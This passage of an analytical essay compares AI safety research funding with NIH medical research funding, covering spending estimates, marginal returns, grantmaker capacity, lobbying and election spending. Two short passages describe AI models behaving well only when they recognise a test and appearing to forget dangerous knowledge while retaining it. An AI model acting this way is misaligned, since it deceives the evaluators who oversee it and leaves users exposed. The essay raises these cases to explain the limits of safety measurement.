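| Philanthropy | 2026 | 570–1,170 |
| Companies | Mid-2026 | 830–3,090 |
| Governments | 2023–24, adjusted | 50–200 |
| Universities' own funds | 2023 | 0–60 |
| Total | | 1,450–4,520 |

The best current estimate of the total is therefore between about $1.5 billion and $4.5 billion a year. The uncertainty is mainly about company spending, and a single disclosure from OpenAI or Google could change the estimate by more than all government spending combined. But even the low end is about 30 times the top of Ord's range for 2020, so calculations that still use his figure greatly overstate how neglected the field is. Some of the increase reflects better counting, since Ord's figure did not include what labs spent on compute.

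### One field, three totals

These ranges include company spending only where the company labels it safety research, but they include philanthropic grants of every kind. The last table uses the same facts and changes only the definition of safety spending.

The narrow definition covers research on alignment and control, as the 80,000 Hours headcount does. This research is assumed to make up half of labelled safety compute, half of safety staff and half of philanthropic grants. The middle definition includes all labelled safety work and half the cost of mixed-purpose research. The broad definition counts mixed-purpose research in full, as the NIH does with a project on HIV and tuberculosis, and adds the classifiers that protect users day to day.

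Two inputs are assumptions: mixed-purpose research uses 10% of research compute, and classifiers use 4% of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's invented report. Anthropic is the only company whose compute is included, at the higher of its two estimates. The philanthropic figure is the middle of its range.

| $ million a year | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety compute | 490 | 970 | 970 |
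| Mixed-purpose research | 0 | 810 | 1,620 |
| Safety classifiers | 0 | 0 | 890 |
| Safety staff at companies | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Philanthropic grants | 440 | 870 | 870 |
| Governments and universities | 50 | 150 | 260 |
| Total | 1,070 | 2,980 | 4,790 |

The broad total is four and a half times the narrow one. If other companies together used twice as much compute as Anthropic for each purpose, the narrow total would rise to about $2 billion and the broad one to almost $12 billion.

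Classifiers are the most doubtful item to include, because running one is closer to providing security than to doing research. The NIH would not count a hospital's daily supply of antibiotics as medical research. Without classifiers, the broad total is $3.9 billion. Mixed-purpose research is harder to exclude, because some of it has clearly made models safer. It is also the largest item in the broad column, and the 10% used to estimate it is a guess.

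## What additional research money buys

Exact figures for current spending and the size of the risk would not be enough to determine what another $100 million would achieve. If two problems impose equal burdens but research can reduce only one of them, that one should get more research money.

Two people can agree that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and still want very different research budgets, if one thinks alignment is a hard engineering problem that too few people are working on and the other thinks nobody can solve it in time. The second person has less reason to fund research, though they may want to ban the most advanced systems. Jones had to assume how effective AI safety spending would be, whereas health researchers have at least tried to measure the effect of medical research.

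### What a lucky grant buys in medicine

Funders favour fields that look likely to produce results. If cancer research gets more money after a breakthrough and new drugs follow, the breakthrough may explain both the money and the drugs. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by looking for NIH money that fields had received more or less by luck.

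The luck comes from the way the NIH separates ranking from funding. Panels organised by type of science, such as cell signalling, rank the applications, and institutes organised by disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, pay for them. Each institute has to fund applications in order of their rank within their own panels until its budget runs out, at a cutoff called the payline. It can't favour a fashionable field by funding lower-ranked applications from that field's panel. An application just above the payline is therefore probably about as good as one just below it.

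In an example that Azoulay and colleagues use, ten cancer applications fall close to the payline, and each asks for $2 million. Five concern cell signalling and five concern the physiology of tumours. The institute can fund five of the ten, so each field should expect to get half of what it asked for:

Expected for each field: 2.5 grants × $2 million = $5 million  
Cell signalling: 2 grants = $4 million, a windfall of −$1 million  
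Tumour physiology: 3 grants = $6 million, a windfall of +$1 million

Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, science and year between 1980 and 2005, using the 25 applications on either side of each payline. A field's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, as one would expect if the windfalls were luck.

They then counted all company patents in each research area, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. If public money had only replaced what companies would have spent anyway, the total would not have risen. It rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million in NIH funding, with an uncertainty range of about zero to 5.4. This suggests a benefit, but the data do not quite rule out the possibility that there was none.

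A patent does not by itself make patients healthier. The same $10 million produced only 0.08 patents on drugs that had reached late-stage trials or approval, or about one for every $130 million. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that companies gained at most about $30 million from the $10 million, based on another economist's estimate that the stock market values a drug-industry patent at $11.2 million. The gain to patients could be larger or smaller.

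At least half of the benefit was in other diseases. In separate estimates, $10 million in research funding for one disease led to 1.4 patents mainly about that disease and 2.2 mainly about others. Measuring the results of cancer research only in cancer will therefore miss much of what the money bought.

### Why falling burden is a harder test

Nimgaonkar and colleagues looked for an effect on health itself. For 38 groups of diseases, they compared total NIH funding from 2006 to 2017 with the percentage change in age-adjusted DALYs over the same period. They found no significant relationship, with funding accounting for about 0.5% of the variation. Better-funded diseases did slightly better on average, but the margin of error was more than four times the size of the effect.

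This is weak evidence that research does nothing. Research that the NIH funded in 2016 could hardly have reduced illness by 2017, and even research funded in 2006 had only 11 years to do so. Medical research often takes longer. Of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, only a fifth had led within ten years to research cited in a patent, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

Burden can also influence funding. Deaths from drug overdoses nearly tripled between 1999 and 2016, partly because of fentanyl, and the NIH responded with a $500 million research programme. Suppose that without any research the burden of overdoses would have grown by 50% and that of asthma would have stayed the same. If the NIH spends heavily on overdoses and the research prevents 20 points of that growth, the data will show:

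Overdoses: large budget, burden up 30%  
Asthma: small budget, burden unchanged

The research worked, but the comparison makes it look useless or harmful. Spillovers hide its benefits too. If cancer research also reduces heart disease, both burdens fall, so comparing them understates the research's effect.

There is therefore reasonable evidence that an additional medical research grant produces something companies find useful, but much weaker evidence of how many years of healthy life it adds. This is true even with decades of grants to study, dozens of diseases to compare, and a death certificate for nearly every death.

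### Stand-ins for a catastrophe that did not happen

If no AI catastrophe occurs, nobody will be able to count the deaths a particular research project prevented. So funders have to judge safety research by something they can observe, but all the usual measures can improve while the danger stays the same.

Papers are the easiest output to count, but the NIH data suggest that such counts can be a poor measure of progress toward the goal. About 43% of NIH grants led to research cited in a patent, but even after 20 years fewer than 5% had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug. Judged by patents alone, nearly half of the grants would seem to have succeeded, and papers are a step further from an approved drug than patents are.

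Adoption by AI companies is stronger evidence that a technique is useful, because their engineers have to spend time on it. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives several examples from its programme, in which people who know the field choose where to send donors' money. One is a $2,500 grant in 2023 to Neuronpedia, which went on to build tools, now used by DeepMind and Anthropic, for studying the inner workings of models. But a company may adopt a tool because it helps to make a better product, and might have built something similar without the grant. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with the second of these problems by counting every patent in a field. A funder of safety tools would need to estimate what the companies would have done without the grant.

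Measured reductions in harmful behaviour are closer to the goal. Another Manifund grant, of $190,000, paid consultants to write roughly 3,600 questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers now use the questions as a standard test of methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A low score is encouraging, but the model may have learned to fail these questions while keeping knowledge that an attacker could extract in another way.

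A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Imagine one that misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never in a test it recognises. New training makes it better at recognising tests and changes nothing else:

Recognises 50% of tests: 10% × 50% = 5% measured misbehaviour  
Recognises 90% of tests: 10% × 10% = 1% measured misbehaviour

The measured rate has fallen by four fifths, and users are no safer.

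Some grantmakers look instead at how much money a project raises later. In August 2023 Manifund's grantmakers gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that has since received $160 million. Manifund treats its early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme has cost. This shows that Manifund spotted a group that a much larger funder came to admire. It isn't evidence that the research works, since a research budget is a cost rather than a result, and the two funders may share mistaken ideas about what will help.

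The best available measure is probably a fall in harmful behaviour on tests that the researchers did not design and the AI system cannot recognise as tests. Even this measure covers only the kinds of harm someone has thought to test for. Gan's model avoids the problem by defining safety knowledge as whatever lowers the risk of catastrophe, but nobody can yet measure this reduction in risk directly.

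### Money waiting for people

Good projects going unfunded for lack of money would be one sign of a high marginal return. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a funding round for alignment research that attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute does not say how many of the rejected proposals deserved money, and a popular call will attract some weak ones, but 41 of those it rejected were good enough for the shortlist.

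NIH data suggest that grant applications just below the funding cutoff may be nearly as good as those just above it. Azoulay and colleagues examined 8,704 grants that the NIH had funded near its cutoffs and found no significant relationship between a grant's rank and the papers or patents it produced. But reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones over the whole range.

Mowshowitz was one of the evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says he would have been happy to see his choices get "vastly more money" than the round had. The evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider in a job that was meant to take 30 hours.

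The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is limited mainly by staff time. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is far above the $240–400 million in the table of philanthropic funders, and using it would raise total giving for 2026 to about $1.3–1.8 billion, although some of the commitments cover two or three years of spending. Even with this increase, Coefficient Giving expects to reject many good proposals.

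Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, that money will usually go unspent for another year. The organization had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied.

A commenter found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. A staff member replied that a good group may still lack money because it wants other donors, because its needs have changed since the last grant, or because nobody has had time to look at its request. The group may also have plans that would do some good but fall below the return that Coefficient Giving requires. The first three reasons only delay funding, while the last reflects a judgement that more money would do too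 little good.

Funders differ greatly in how much each employee has to place. From the rough figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the expected giving for 2026 works out as follows:

| Funder | Expected giving | Staff | Giving per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |

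Researchers may be scarce as well. Suppose donors give $100 million more to a field with 1,000 researchers and nobody new can join this year. Groups competing for the same people raise everyone's pay by $100,000, and the amount of research stays the same. If people could join and the higher pay attracted someone from capability research, safety research would gain a researcher and capability research would lose one. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest groups to ask for larger salary budgets. The benefit of those budgets depends mostly on where the new staff come from.

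The supply of people seems able to grow. The British round attracted mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, and Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund for early projects. It thinks the real shortage is of organisations to employ people, and that more founders would come forward if they could count on early funding. A pilot project may be unable to run without a first grant of $25,000.

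Almost all of this evidence comes from people trying to raise money or recruit staff. Coefficient Giving's account is still informative, because it has over $1 billion to commit and describes its problem as a lack of people. Giving it another dollar would probably achieve little this year. A donor who can judge projects, or who pays to train people who can, may do much better.

### When more money does harm

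Some safety research also speeds up capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did by making chatbots more useful. This leaves less time for other safety research, so such work helps overall only if it lowers risk by more than that other research would have in the lost time. Suppose a project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but bring powerful AI forward by six months, and other researchers would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points in that time. Overall, the project would raise the risk by 0.1 points.

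Gan tested plans that a regulator must commit to before knowing how safety research works. Under one set of assumptions, this ignorance could add up to 5.9 percentage points of risk. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities removed all of that added risk, while learning whether safety research was weak removed none of it. Advancing capabilities is partly beneficial in Gan's model because customers lose less when capabilities arrive sooner. The regulator can then ask for more safety research without increasing customers' losses, but this helps only if it knows to ask.

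Grants can also strengthen the wrong organisation. Coefficient Giving once made a grant to OpenAI, now a leader in the race to build more capable systems, and a commenter on the recruitment post thinks the grant "looks fairly terrible" in hindsight. Its effect is hard to judge because OpenAI has raised far more from investors.

Very large sums carry further risks. Nan Ransohoff, whom EA Funds cites, estimates that people made rich by AI could intend to give away another $37–100 billion a year, across all causes. Mowshowitz expects new donors to choose safe, easily understood projects by default, to come under the influence of people with other interests, or to fall for fraud. If funding surges and then suddenly stops, new groups may also be unable to pay their staff.

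Grantmakers are giving themselves less time to notice mistakes. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants above $20 million this year, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The mathematics institute got its initial grant 12 days after the first conversation. Moving quickly is useful if the danger is close, but it makes an expensive error more likely.

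These objections apply much more to the $100 billion a year that Jones calls easy to justify than to another $10 million for a group with a good record. They are also more convincing against some kinds of research than others. A better way to detect deception in finished models, for example, is less likely than a new training method to speed up development of the next model.

### Why returns could still be high

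AI safety is young enough that a few cheap projects may be worth far more than all the rest. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. The return is therefore hard to judge from a sample. If 99 of 100 grants of $50,000 achieve nothing and one produces $50 million of benefit, the grants together return ten times their cost. But a reviewer who examines 20 of them at random has an 80% chance of seeing only failures.

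The same pattern is a reason to be careful with Manifund's list of successes. The grants that looked best afterwards show how good a lucky outcome can be, but they are of little help in judging the next application.

Software is also cheap to copy. Treating another million patients with a drug means making another million courses of the drug. But once a research group publishes a better way to test models, every AI company can use it. The benefit of one discovery therefore grows with the number and importance of the systems it protects. But some companies may not use a discovery, particularly if it slows their products down.

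AI systems that do research could ease the shortage of people, since a funder can buy more computing power within weeks, faster than it can train scientists. Claude's lead role in about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development shows that this is already practical. The same systems also speed up capability research, so safety research advances relative to it only if the systems spend enough time on safety or are especially good at it. Their findings also have to be checked, and if people do most of the checking, researchers' time remains the limit.

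### Gan's case for spending early

If returns are high, a funder still has to decide when to spend. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, which research adds to and which lowers all later danger. The model covers the period from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. With S as the stock of knowledge:

danger in a given month = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

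Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger in every later month. When safety gets 5% of a lab's compute, S grows by 0.086 a month, which is enough to halve the danger roughly every eight months. More compute has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% makes S grow only 36% faster.

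The table shows the probability of catastrophe under different plans. Every plan leaves half of the compute for capability research. The last three take the extra safety compute from customers, who lose the same amount of service in each, about two months' worth.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% |
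| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Spending early helps because three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability development, which begins around month 15. By month 12, the two-stage plan has lowered the danger by 48% compared with full speed, while the constant-share plan has lowered it by 31%. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

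The fall from 75% to 51% is a scenario based on Gan's assumptions, not evidence that research works this well. The 75% and the judgement that careful regulation could lower it to 40% both come from the AI Futures Project. Gan interprets that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and sets the productivity of research to match the 40% figure. Recalculating the two-stage plan with research half as productive, and the risk at full speed still at 75%, gives a 64% chance of catastrophe, or 73% if research is a tenth as productive.

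If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best stepped plan lowers it to 14%. The plan removes about half of the risk in both cases because the assumed productivity is much the same. Gan also assumes that the risk ends once AI outperforms the top experts. If it continues, one of the plans Gan tests leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The advice to spend early is less sensitive to the starting risk, but it could fail if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the period but don't make safety research more productive. Waiting can be the better choice only if the productivity of safety research more than triples. It would do so if AI systems helped safety researchers as much as Gan assumes they help capability researchers, but that alone would not be enough to make waiting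 better.

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds have a different reason for spending early, which is that organisations need time to hire and plan. That reason would still apply if AI systems became much more productive at research. Groups that grow now would be ready to choose problems for those systems and check their answers, whereas a donor who waited for the best systems might find too few people able to direct them.

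## How advocacy and lobbying shape research budgets

In American medicine, research funding has depended a good deal on who asks for it, not just on the size of a problem and what research could do about it. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, Best (2012) followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 and found that advocacy changed both which diseases got research money and how officials argued about funding.

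### What advocates won

According to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best measured advocacy using the tax records of disease charities and the congressional hearings at which advocates testified. She compared these with yearly deaths from each disease and with research spending by the NIH and a Defense Department medical programme. Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more over the period studied than diseases with weaker ones.

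Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* puts the effect at $25,000 of extra research money the next year for every $1,000 spent on lobbying. That ratio can't hold at every scale, since $500 million of lobbying would then bring in $12.5 billion, nearly the whole NIH budget of the late 1990s. Some of the $25,000 may also be due to news coverage of a disease, which interests members of Congress directly and also increases donations to the disease's charities, so they can afford more lobbying.

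Lung and liver cancer got smaller yearly funding increases than Best's model predicted from their death tolls and advocacy, probably because people associate them with smoking and drinking. Best traces this to a change in how Congress saw the beneficiaries of research. Policymakers used to think of the general public, but advocates taught them to think of patients with a particular disease, which made it easy to start asking which patients deserved help. Pancreatic cancer faces a different problem, because it often kills patients before they have time to tell their stories.

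Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012) adds that advocacy drew money away from diseases that affect disadvantaged groups, such as women and Black Americans. This pattern has at least one famous exception, breast cancer. In the article, Best says Congress listens to disease advocates because, unlike most lobbyists, they do not profit directly from the spending they ask for.

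### "Dollars per death"

AIDS activists protested against a weak early response, and the disease eventually received more research money than any other. Advocates for other diseases then complained that theirs received fewer "dollars per death". *The Attack of the Killer Causes* (Kaplan, 2000) describes the chart they showed to Congress and to their own supporters. The last column below is calculated from the chart's figures.

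| Cause | Deaths in 1994 | NIH funding in 1996 | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 42,100 | $1,411 million | $33,500 |
| Kidney disease | 23,000 | $327 million | $14,200 |
| Diabetes | 56,700 | $299 million | $5,300 |
| Cancer | 534,300 | $2,571 million | $4,800 |
| Heart disease | 732,400 | $852 million | $1,200 |
| Stroke | 153,300 | $120 million | $800 |

Almost any disease looks neglected when compared with AIDS. The head of a national breast cancer alliance showed the chart at a 1998 symposium, and the American Diabetes Association complained that the government spent $7 on AIDS and breast cancer research for every $1 it spent on diabetes. That ratio combines the budgets for two diseases. By Gross and colleagues' count, both breast cancer and diabetes were generously funded for the harm they caused. A stroke charity could have used the same chart to argue that stroke was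 neglected compared with either one.

The campaign also helped create the field that now studies such questions. Congress demanded that the NIH explain its priorities, then ordered the Institute of Medicine's 1998 study. So many advocates wanted to testify that the organisers chose speakers by lottery. The institute thought the NIH's system had generally worked well, but the Washington Post reprinted the dollars-per-death chart from the report's appendix. Gross and colleagues published their comparison of funding and burden in 1999.

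The institute had also recommended better data on funding by disease. *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* traces the database to that recommendation and to a 2006 order from Congress. The NIH categories that Ballreich and colleagues matched to diseases come from this database.

Defenders of AIDS funding responded partly with arguments about how to measure spending and disease burden. Gregg Gonsalves, an AIDS advocate, said that the NIH's AIDS total included a lot of basic research on viruses and immunity, while its skin cancer total included only work specifically on skin cancer. Jeff Levi of George Washington University, a former AIDS lobbyist, told Kaplan that burden was becoming an accepted way to set priorities. So he and a colleague were preparing a new measure that would count the global spread of an infectious disease.

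So a measure of burden can come out of the same dispute over funding that people later use it to judge. Such a measure can still be accurate. Heart disease did kill 17 times as many Americans as AIDS in 1994, and Levi had a good point about infection. But each side had a reason to prefer the measure that favoured it.

Advocacy also affects how to interpret the correlation between funding and burden. Best found that policymakers pressed the NIH to bring spending closer to mortality, although NIH officials preferred scientific criteria. If the pressure worked, advocacy produced some of the match. The evidence that it worked is mixed. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl's results suggest that after 1996 funding came to follow deaths more closely, but not DALYs.

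### Separating lobbying from need

Diseases that kill more people may have larger charities and also deserve more research, so a simple correlation between lobbying and funding does not show that lobbying increases funding. In *Can private money buy public science?* (2015), Hegde and Sampat tried to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of research need for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008.

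The researchers compared each disease with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between diseases, such as how sympathetic their patients seem. They also adjusted for changes that affected all the diseases in a given year, and for each disease's deaths, scientific publications and NIH grants in the previous year. The comparison therefore tests whether a disease did better after a year in which its advocates lobbied more than usual.

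The influence they found is indirect. More lobbying is associated with more "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills in which Congress urges the NIH to study a disease. The NIH then appears to respond with special calls for proposals on that disease. They estimate that doubling lobbying spending was associated with about 0.17 more soft earmarks the next year, or roughly one extra every six years. The margin of error runs from almost no extra earmarks to one every three years.

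Soft earmarks were in turn followed by more money through the special calls. For grants that scientists proposed themselves, the estimated relationship was less than a third as strong and could easily have been zero. Special calls make up less than a third of NIH grants, so lobbyists have little influence over most of the money. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at 3–15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

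Critics of lobbying say that it diverts money to diseases with influential supporters. Hegde and Sampat suggest that it may also give policymakers useful information, because it was most effective when deaths had risen or scientists had made an advance. Nobody at the NIH or in Congress can follow 955 rare diseases closely. In 1999 scientists traced Rett syndrome, a severe disorder that mostly affects girls, to a single gene, and within two years the number of papers on it rose from 52 a year to 122. The International Rett Syndrome Association, which lobbied during this period, had a strong incentive to tell Congress about this progress.

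Their appendix supports this only in part. When deaths from a disease rose by 10%, spending on lobbying for it rose by only about 0.5% the next year. In the model that did not compare each disease with itself, deaths, hospital stays and publications together explained only about 4% of the variation in lobbying. Lobbyists may pass on information when a disease changes, but whether a disease has lobbyists at all depends mostly on other factors. In the models that included lobbying, a rise in deaths did not by itself lead to more soft earmarks. Patients with no organisation to lobby for them may therefore be overlooked even when more of them are dying.

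The design has two other limits. Adjusting for deaths and publications doesn't account for events that may raise donations, lobbying and congressional interest together, such as a film star announcing a diagnosis. Adjusting for calendar year also hides any effect of lobbying on the total budget. In the late 1990s, some groups stopped attacking AIDS funding and campaigned together to double the NIH's budget, and Congress raised it by 15% in each of the first two years. Comparing diseases within a year cannot detect that success, but the total budget is the main question for AI safety.

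### AI companies and campaigners

Disease groups mostly ask Congress for research money, while AI companies mostly lobby over rules. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, names data centres and controls on advanced models as the main subjects of the companies' lobbying. Rules can still change research budgets. For example, a law requiring companies to test every new model for dangerous abilities would raise safety spending without government grants.

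In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million. Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, both far more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the same quarter, Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. These totals cover only companies, so they don't show how spending by independent safety groups compares.

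Campaign spending is easier to divide by side. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI before the November 2026 midterms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
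| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Andreessen and Horowitz are investors, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

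Anthropic's involvement makes it hard to say how much the "safety side" spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers and a few rich individuals to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, and it treats Anthropic as part of the industry. One campaigner for more oversight told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" is against regulation, but in the Bores race, the side that wanted stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. However, much of Public First's support comes from Anthropic, which sells AI, so the group's budget is a poor guide to what independent safety groups can afford. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

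It is hard to tell from the results whether the money worked. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election seat was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on safe seats is a cheap way to build a record of victories, but candidates who were going to win anyway may still be grateful for the support, so the success rate does not measure influence.

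Public opinion may have mattered more. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Sledge attributes the networks' caution to anger about data centres and jobs. People can already see those harms. A risk of extinction has no patients or bereaved relatives to testify about it, so it shares pancreatic cancer's problem in an extreme form. Advocates can speak for future victims, as Public First does when it asks for safeguards, but they can't speak from experience. If Congress responds to organised sufferers, it will probably attend to electricity bills first.

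### Who gains from a high or low estimate

An organisation that studies AI catastrophe can raise more money if donors believe the risk is high, while an AI company can avoid expensive rules if politicians believe it is low. But a company can also benefit from warning about the risk, which can make its product sound powerful, and from rules it already follows, which may cost its rivals more. Most safety researchers probably believed the risk was high before anyone paid them to study it.

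According to Best, Congress trusts patients' advocates because the research money goes to someone else. AI safety groups have a weaker claim to that trust, because the organisation that warns about the danger often does the research as well.

A reader can allow for such interests without ignoring everyone who has one. Take an invented reader who gives a 20% chance that the risk is high. A safety group would publish an alarming estimate 95% of the time if the risk were high, and 80% of the time if it were low. For a company executive, the figures are 40% and 5%. The reader's odds start at 0.25, and each alarming estimate changes them as follows:

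Safety group: 0.25 × 95 ÷ 80 = 0.30, or a 23% chance that the risk is high  
Company executive: 0.25 × 40 ÷ 5 = 2, or a 67% chance

The safety group's warning barely changes the reader's mind, because the group would probably have issued it anyway. A reassuring estimate from the same group would lower the chance to 6%. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve the most attention, if the reader has identified that interest correctly.

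Critics have raised the same objection to the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Lashkari quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer and researcher who says effective altruists worried about extinction funded, worded and analysed the survey, and calls it part of "a well-funded panic campaign". Lashkari also quotes Dietterich's complaint that the survey focuses on how much people should worry instead of carefully analysing the risks.

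Defenders of the survey have a good answer to the suggestion that its results merely repeat the organisers' views. The organisers chose only the questions, and most of the respondents presumably earn their living by making AI more capable. If self-interest shaped their answers, it should have lowered their estimates. The respondents were also not all alarmists, since slightly more of them wanted faster progress than slower.

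It answers the complaint about wording less well, because wording can shift the estimates even of people with no stake in the result. Critics and organisers could write the next set of questions together, which would resolve some of the dispute without requiring either side to be neutral.

People's interests also affect which measure they choose, as they did with AIDS. At a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, the expected toll worldwide is 8 million deaths a year. The estimated $1.5–4.5 billion spent on AI safety research is then $190–560 per expected death, less than any cause in the dollars-per-death table received in 1996, even before adjusting for inflation. Someone who counts only deaths that have already happened, and finds 100 a year, would get $15–45 million per death and call the field heavily overfunded. Advocates have a reason to prefer the first calculation and opponents the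 second, though both use the same budget.

### Donors instead of lobbyists

Philanthropists provide most of the money for independent safety research, so it depends less on Congress than medical research does. Coefficient Giving alone provides between a third and three quarters of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2026, depending on whether one uses the estimate of its grants or its own figure for commitments.

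AI safety philanthropy in 2026 is as concentrated as it would be if between two and four funders gave equal amounts. This figure is based on a measure of concentration that economists often use, the sum of each funder's squared share of the total. Dividing one by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders.

Donors' convictions probably affect independent safety research more than lobbying affects the NIH. Based on Hegde and Sampat's figures, 3–15% of new spending might go elsewhere if lobbying for rare diseases stopped. A third or more of philanthropic funding for safety research could disappear if the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money decided another cause was more urgent.

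Lobbyists try to direct public money, while donors spend their own, so the closest equivalent to lobbying in private funding is whatever persuaded the donor. Books, friends and advisers such as Longview may all have helped, but no law requires anyone to disclose such influence the way lobbyists disclose their spending. Private and public funding also overlap. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the National Science Foundation's (NSF) safety grants may have drawn in up to $15 million of public money, or it may have added to a programme that the NSF would have run anyway.

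Concentrating funding among a few donors can be useful. Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy* summarises Best's later book, *Common Enemies* (2019), which found that disease campaigns, with the exception of HIV/AIDS, tend to choose narrow targets and avoid stigmatised diseases and controversial goals. A campaign that depends on millions of small donations has good reason to avoid controversy, whereas a billionaire can fund research on an abstract danger that most people have never considered, years before the issue attracts a following.

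When a field relies on a few donors, their mistakes can spread through all of it. If the main donors care mostly about extinction, researchers who study biased algorithms or mass unemployment may find less money, much as lung cancer researchers did for a different reason. The donors may also fund the studies that later confirm their view of the risk. Those studies could still be right, but a large philanthropic budget is weak evidence that many people have independently judged the danger to be serious.

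### The data an estimate would need

To estimate how much advocacy changes AI safety budgets, a researcher would first need those budgets by year and topic. The NIH's database provides this for diseases, and Congress had to order the NIH to create it. For AI, government funders would have to label grants by purpose, and companies would have to publish their safety spending every year under the same definition. A single total would not be enough, because a researcher could not separate the effect of advocacy from that of better models. Budgets for ten topics, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in ten countries over ten years would give 1,000 observations, compared with Hegde and Sampat's 9,550.

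The researcher would also need advocacy figures for the same topics and years. Hegde and Sampat used lobbying disclosures and included only organisations that had declared an interest in research on at least one of the diseases studied. An AI company's lobbying total may cover data centres, chip exports, copyright and safety, so the researcher would have to read the filings and identify requests that could affect safety research. Testimony at hearings and the tax records of non-profits, which Best used, would help the researcher include groups that spend little on professional lobbyists.

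Need is harder to measure because most of these AI topics have no equivalent of a death count. Tests of what models can do, and forecasts that researchers collected before a campaign began, would be better measures than the campaigners' own estimates. Without such a measure, lobbying might appear to have increased funding when both rose in response to a frightening new model.

The main donors' risk estimates over time, the grants they rejected and the value of their fortunes would be useful records for studying philanthropy. A fortune can grow for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If a donor's safety grants rose with the price of their shares while their estimate of the risk stayed the same, wealth would explain the increase better than new evidence would. Shares in AI companies would be less useful here, because the advances that raise their price may also raise the risk.

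## Tests that could be run on AI safety funding

Only some of the health researchers' methods would work on AI safety. The table shows whether the data for each method exist, whether the method still works when the main harm has not happened, and whether its results could count against the claim that the field is underfunded.

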